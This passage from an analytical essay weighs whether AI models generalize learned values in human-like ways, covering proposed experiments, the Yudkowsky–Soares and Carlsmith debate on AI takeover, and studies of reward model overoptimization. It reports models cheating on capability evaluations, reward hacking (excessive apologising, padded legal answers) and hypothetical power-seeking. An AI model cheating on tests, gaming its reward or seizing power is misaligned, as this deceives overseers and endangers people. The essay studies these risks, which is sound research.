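They would then sort each model's errors by cause, using separate tests for input format, data, training objective, architecture and inductive bias. For each group, they would measure error consistency with people and how often the model gives the same wrong answers as people. If the argument is right, errors that come from inductive bias should predict how values generalize, while errors from the tokenizer should not. If both predicted it equally well, the likely explanation would be something they share, such as the model's general quality.

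To compare how people and models learn values, a team would need to give both the same lessons. It could write a code of conduct for an imaginary firm, teach it through a few dozen cases, and then test both groups on new ones. For example, the lessons might include only human customers, and the new cases might include a customer's software. The models should learn the code of conduct through training and not just read it in a prompt, since models can handle the two differently. Testing several hundred people would show how much human answers vary. A model's answers would count as inhuman only if they fell outside that range, either individually or in combination.

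The tests should cover what models do as well as what they say. An agent could handle invoices, some with errors in the firm's favour and some with errors against it, and answer questions whose honest answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". The cases would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train on them.

Capability is the most obvious source of a false result, because better models may have both more human-like errors and better values. Let E be the human-likeness of a model's errors, V the human-likeness of its value generalization and C its capability. The correlation between E and V that remains after allowing for C is

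(r_EV − r_EC × r_VC) / √((1 − r_EC²)(1 − r_VC²)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors and values correlate at 0.5, errors and capability at 0.7, and values and capability at 0.6. Controlling for capability reduces the correlation between errors and values to about 0.14. This correction depends on a sound measure of capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats can look more capable than it is, so researchers would have to check how each model got its score.

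An experiment on a single model would be more convincing than any correlation. Researchers could take several copies of a vision-language model and train some to judge and count objects more as people do, others on similarities between acts, and a control group on something irrelevant for the same amount of time. They would then teach every copy the same code of conduct. If the copies with more human-like vision also applied the code of conduct to software more as people do, that would be the first direct evidence that making a model's vision more human-like makes its generalization on values more human-like too. If only the training on similarities between acts had this effect, the result would agree with Wynn and colleagues, and odd mistakes about pictures would be of very little use for predicting how a model generalizes on values.

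## How much would inhuman generalization on values matter?

Until someone tests this directly, we can't rule out that models will extend values to new cases in inhuman ways. How bad that would be depends on which cases the models get wrong and how much power they have. If a firm's model lies to billing programs but never to people, the firm will have accounting problems and may face a lawsuit. Yudkowsky and Soares think that similar flaws in a far more capable system would kill everyone.

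### Strange drives with great power

In November 2025, Carlsmith restated the central argument of their book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* It has three premises:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high ratings in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want contains almost nothing that people value.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives.

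It follows that building superintelligence with current methods would leave a world nearly worthless to people. This argument depends on AI far exceeding human ability, and *The Problem*, an online essay about the danger from AI, argues that it soon would. In board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before vastly surpassing them.

It is less obvious why drives that produce good behaviour today would lead to a worthless world. On another page of their book's online supplement, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a more intelligent system has more options. Our ancestors couldn't make ice cream, for example, and nearly everything people eat today would have been extreme for them. A superintelligence would constantly face options unlike any in its training, so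 Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by current models being strange mostly in extreme cases.

They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if an objective covers only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program told only to minimize a firm's costs could bankrupt a supplier to save another cent.

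Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this claim. They compare two robots. One follows an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an objective unrelated to anything people want, which would probably be catastrophic. They show that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer provides an impractical amount of information. If r* is what the designer wants, r̂ is the objective the agent receives, and k is the length in bits of the message used to convey it, then

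k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

where I measures how much r̂ reveals about r*. A safe objective has to reveal so much that the message becomes impractically long.

In this model, the danger comes from extraordinary competence, so an error like miscounting the fingers on a hand isn't a small version of the catastrophe. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount even produces good outcomes. But the proof assumes that the agent maximizes a fixed objective about outcomes, and critics doubt that future AI must work that way. Developers can also judge an AI's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate what people do.

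### Strange but reliable enough

Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, has some doubts about whether models' drives are so strange. Pre-training gives models human concepts such as honesty before developers try to shape their values. Natural selection couldn't make early humans care about reproductive fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. Models' misconduct so far has also mostly served goals that people can recognise. He still finds it quite plausible that their motives would look alien if we understood them.

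He also thinks people worried about alignment often treat incidents such as the misbehaviour of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic, so the bad cases hardly changed their minds, and that their view also predicts good behaviour from current models.

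It is reasonable to give one badly behaved model more weight as evidence than one well-behaved model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 90% chance of behaving well if alignment is hard and a 95% chance if it is easy. One badly behaved model then doubles the odds that alignment is hard, while one well-behaved model lowers them by only about 5%. But 13 well-behaved models, if they are independent, cancel out the bad one. Somebody who thinks good behaviour is equally likely in both cases can't count either the good models or the bad one as evidence about how hard alignment is.

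In his main reply, Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange. An AI that steers the whole future without accepting correction would need almost perfect values, and he agrees that current methods can't provide them. But he thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that this aim can tolerate more error.

His main analogy is to image classifiers. They misclassify some inputs that no person would, so their concept of a cat isn't quite ours, but they can still be reliable enough on unfamiliar photographs. Picking out the actions that fit an instruction may be similar to picking out the pictures that contain a cat.

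He makes the same point about values by imagining one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI may still be safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Two people, Bob and Sally, may also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases, but we needn't expect Bob to lie in an unusual situation where we trust Sally to be honest.

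How much an inhuman value matters depends partly on the model's job. For example, the rule "make no false statement to the person you are talking with" is a kind of schmonesty. It might never differ from honesty in a chatbot that talks only to people. But because the rule covers only people, in a model that handles invoices it would differ whenever a supplier's program asked a question, which could be every day. Even then, the harm is a series of false answers about invoices, and a further argument is needed to show how this could lead to a takeover.

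Carlsmith thinks that rules about actions tolerate more error because an AI can use them as a filter. For example, it can reject dishonest actions without searching for the most honest one. An AI that searches for the best possible future by its own values is likely to choose one that rates highly because of errors in those values. Pessimists have argued that slightly wrong values would ruin the future, but he has seen no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules would lead an AI to seize power.

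Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. An AI strongly committed to some outcome may also find a way to reach it that its rules don't cover, such as taking power without lying. One reader doubted that current training would make such rules deep enough to hold back a very capable AI. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds smarter than ours to turn down power.

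An AI that could seize power would certainly need to be more reliable than we require an image classifier to be. If it had 1,000 real opportunities to seize power and independently refused each one with probability 99.9%, it would have only about a 37% chance of refusing them all. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict such opportunities, and to test each AI at a fixed level of ability before exposing it to any. This approach seems feasible for systems somewhat more capable than today's, which are his main concern. It is much less convincing for a superintelligence with many ways to take over, and he doesn't want anyone to have to depend on it in that case.

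### Typical faces and extreme ones

Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If we left out only our dislike of boredom, for example, the best future by the remaining values might be a single perfect moment repeated over and over. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But models that learn faces from photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace posted eight unselected faces from a website that generates them, and recalled seeing only one blatant failure on the site, a face made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values might forget boredom, but Grace expects a model trained on many examples to make smaller errors.

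The size of the error can matter a lot. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between comfort (x) and novelty (y), and the value of the result to people is √(xy).

| What the AI maximizes | Comfort | Novelty | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy), as people would | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| x^0.6 × y^0.4 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| x^0.9 × y^0.1 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| x alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |

People lose 2% of the value if the balance is slightly wrong, and all of it if novelty is left out. This supports Grace if the AI's errors are small errors in balance. Yudkowsky now expects larger errors. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he writes that current technology is too poor for a near miss to be likely. He says an AI's values might roughly match ours in training, but what maximizes them elsewhere would be very different from what its developers hoped for.

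Soares made a similar point in reply to Grace: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The website's system uses a generator network to draw faces and a discriminator network that learns to tell them from real photographs. Each new face is a sample from the generator, so it will usually be fairly typical. Finding the most face-like image would mean searching all possible images for the one a network scores highest. Several people in the discussion expected the result to be horrifying, though none reported trying it. When Salvatore and colleagues ran this kind of search for cats, it produced pictures that looked like static.

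Searching for the highest-scoring picture is riskier than picking pictures at random. Suppose that one picture in a million is a meaningless pattern that the network scores higher than any real face. If we pick 100 pictures at random, the chance of getting such a pattern is about 0.01%. If we search ten million pictures and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that it is such a pattern is over 99.99%.

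Grace's defenders replied that people don't use image generators this way. Diffusion models produce likely pictures that match a description, and a planning system could produce likely plans in the same way. The other side answered that sampling likely outputs is not enough for tasks beyond what people can do. Someone who wants an outstanding essay doesn't want the most typical one. Soares wrote that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter".

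Current chatbots fall somewhere in between. Grace's argument fits their pre-training better, and Soares's fits the reinforcement learning that pushes them towards high-scoring answers, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Which argument is the better guide to future AI depends on how strongly developers optimize for the score and how well it still measures what they want when they do.

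### Optimizing against a learned score

Developers often get this score from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when an answering model is pushed hard towards high scores. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized answers for a small one's score, and checked the results with the large one. The true score, from the large model, rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

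In the simplest method, best-of-n, a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The distance d between the resulting answers and the model's usual ones is given by

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and the improvement in the true score closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The whole improvement would be gone at d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion. The team found the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

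More preference data and larger reward models gave better results. A larger answering model didn't exploit the reward model's flaws any faster. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only two sizes of GPT-3-era models.

However, more data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with newer models and found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. They also show that the distance developers let the answering model move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to log M. Their true score came from a large reward model too, so nobody has yet confirmed the formula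 with human judges.

Some flaws in a score do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which still ranks the answers correctly. Flaws do harm when they favour bad answers that optimization can find. Developers can also collect new human feedback as the answers change and retrain the reward model on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that doing this repeatedly slows the problem, though each round helps less than the one before.

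When training does go wrong, the resulting behaviour can look human. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The model being trained kept apologising to earn more reward until training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's training score climbed while its accuracy on 320 new examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. People also pad their work to impress whoever is grading it, so optimising hard for a flawed score can do a lot of damage without producing inhuman behaviour.

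In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the search Soares had in mind, but with words. They used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored either about 128,000 or about 256,000 answers, including fragments of words and code.

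The highest-scoring answers were mostly ones a person might give. One model gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and another from the same developer gave a high score to "freedom". There were some oddities, such as a high score for "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. These results are only limited evidence against Soares, because there are vastly more possible pictures or plans than single words, and therefore many more chances for a flaw to appear.

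The lowest scores were more disturbing. The model that preferred "freedom" ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom, below "jihadists" and most of the code fragments. Christian and colleagues suspect that names for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training, so the reward models learn to penalize the names themselves. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning gay people. That would be a harmful and quite strange generalization from a lesson about avoiding offense, even though that lesson came from human choices.

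### Human values have weak points too

A more human-like AI would not necessarily be safe. Carlsmith points out that, under the classic argument for AI takeover, even an AI with exactly the right goals for the long-term future would take control to achieve them. Machine-learning systems also often fail on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, sees no reason to expect human values to be immune. People may behave sensibly only in a small and poorly defined range of situations, and badly outside it. Dai suggests that cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism may be examples of people exploiting this weakness in others.

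One researcher replied that explicit reasoning should help people notice when somebody is trying to fool them, and that it has worked well in a world very different from the one we evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that this may often protect people from other people. But the two can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want to believe. Dai doubts that the protection would hold against a much more powerful search for persuasive but wrong arguments.

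A model that learned honesty exactly as people do might therefore still give a false "yes" if a supplier's program found a clever enough argument for it. The same weakness limits how much a better reward model can help, because even a perfect copy of human judgement would give high scores to answers that fool people.
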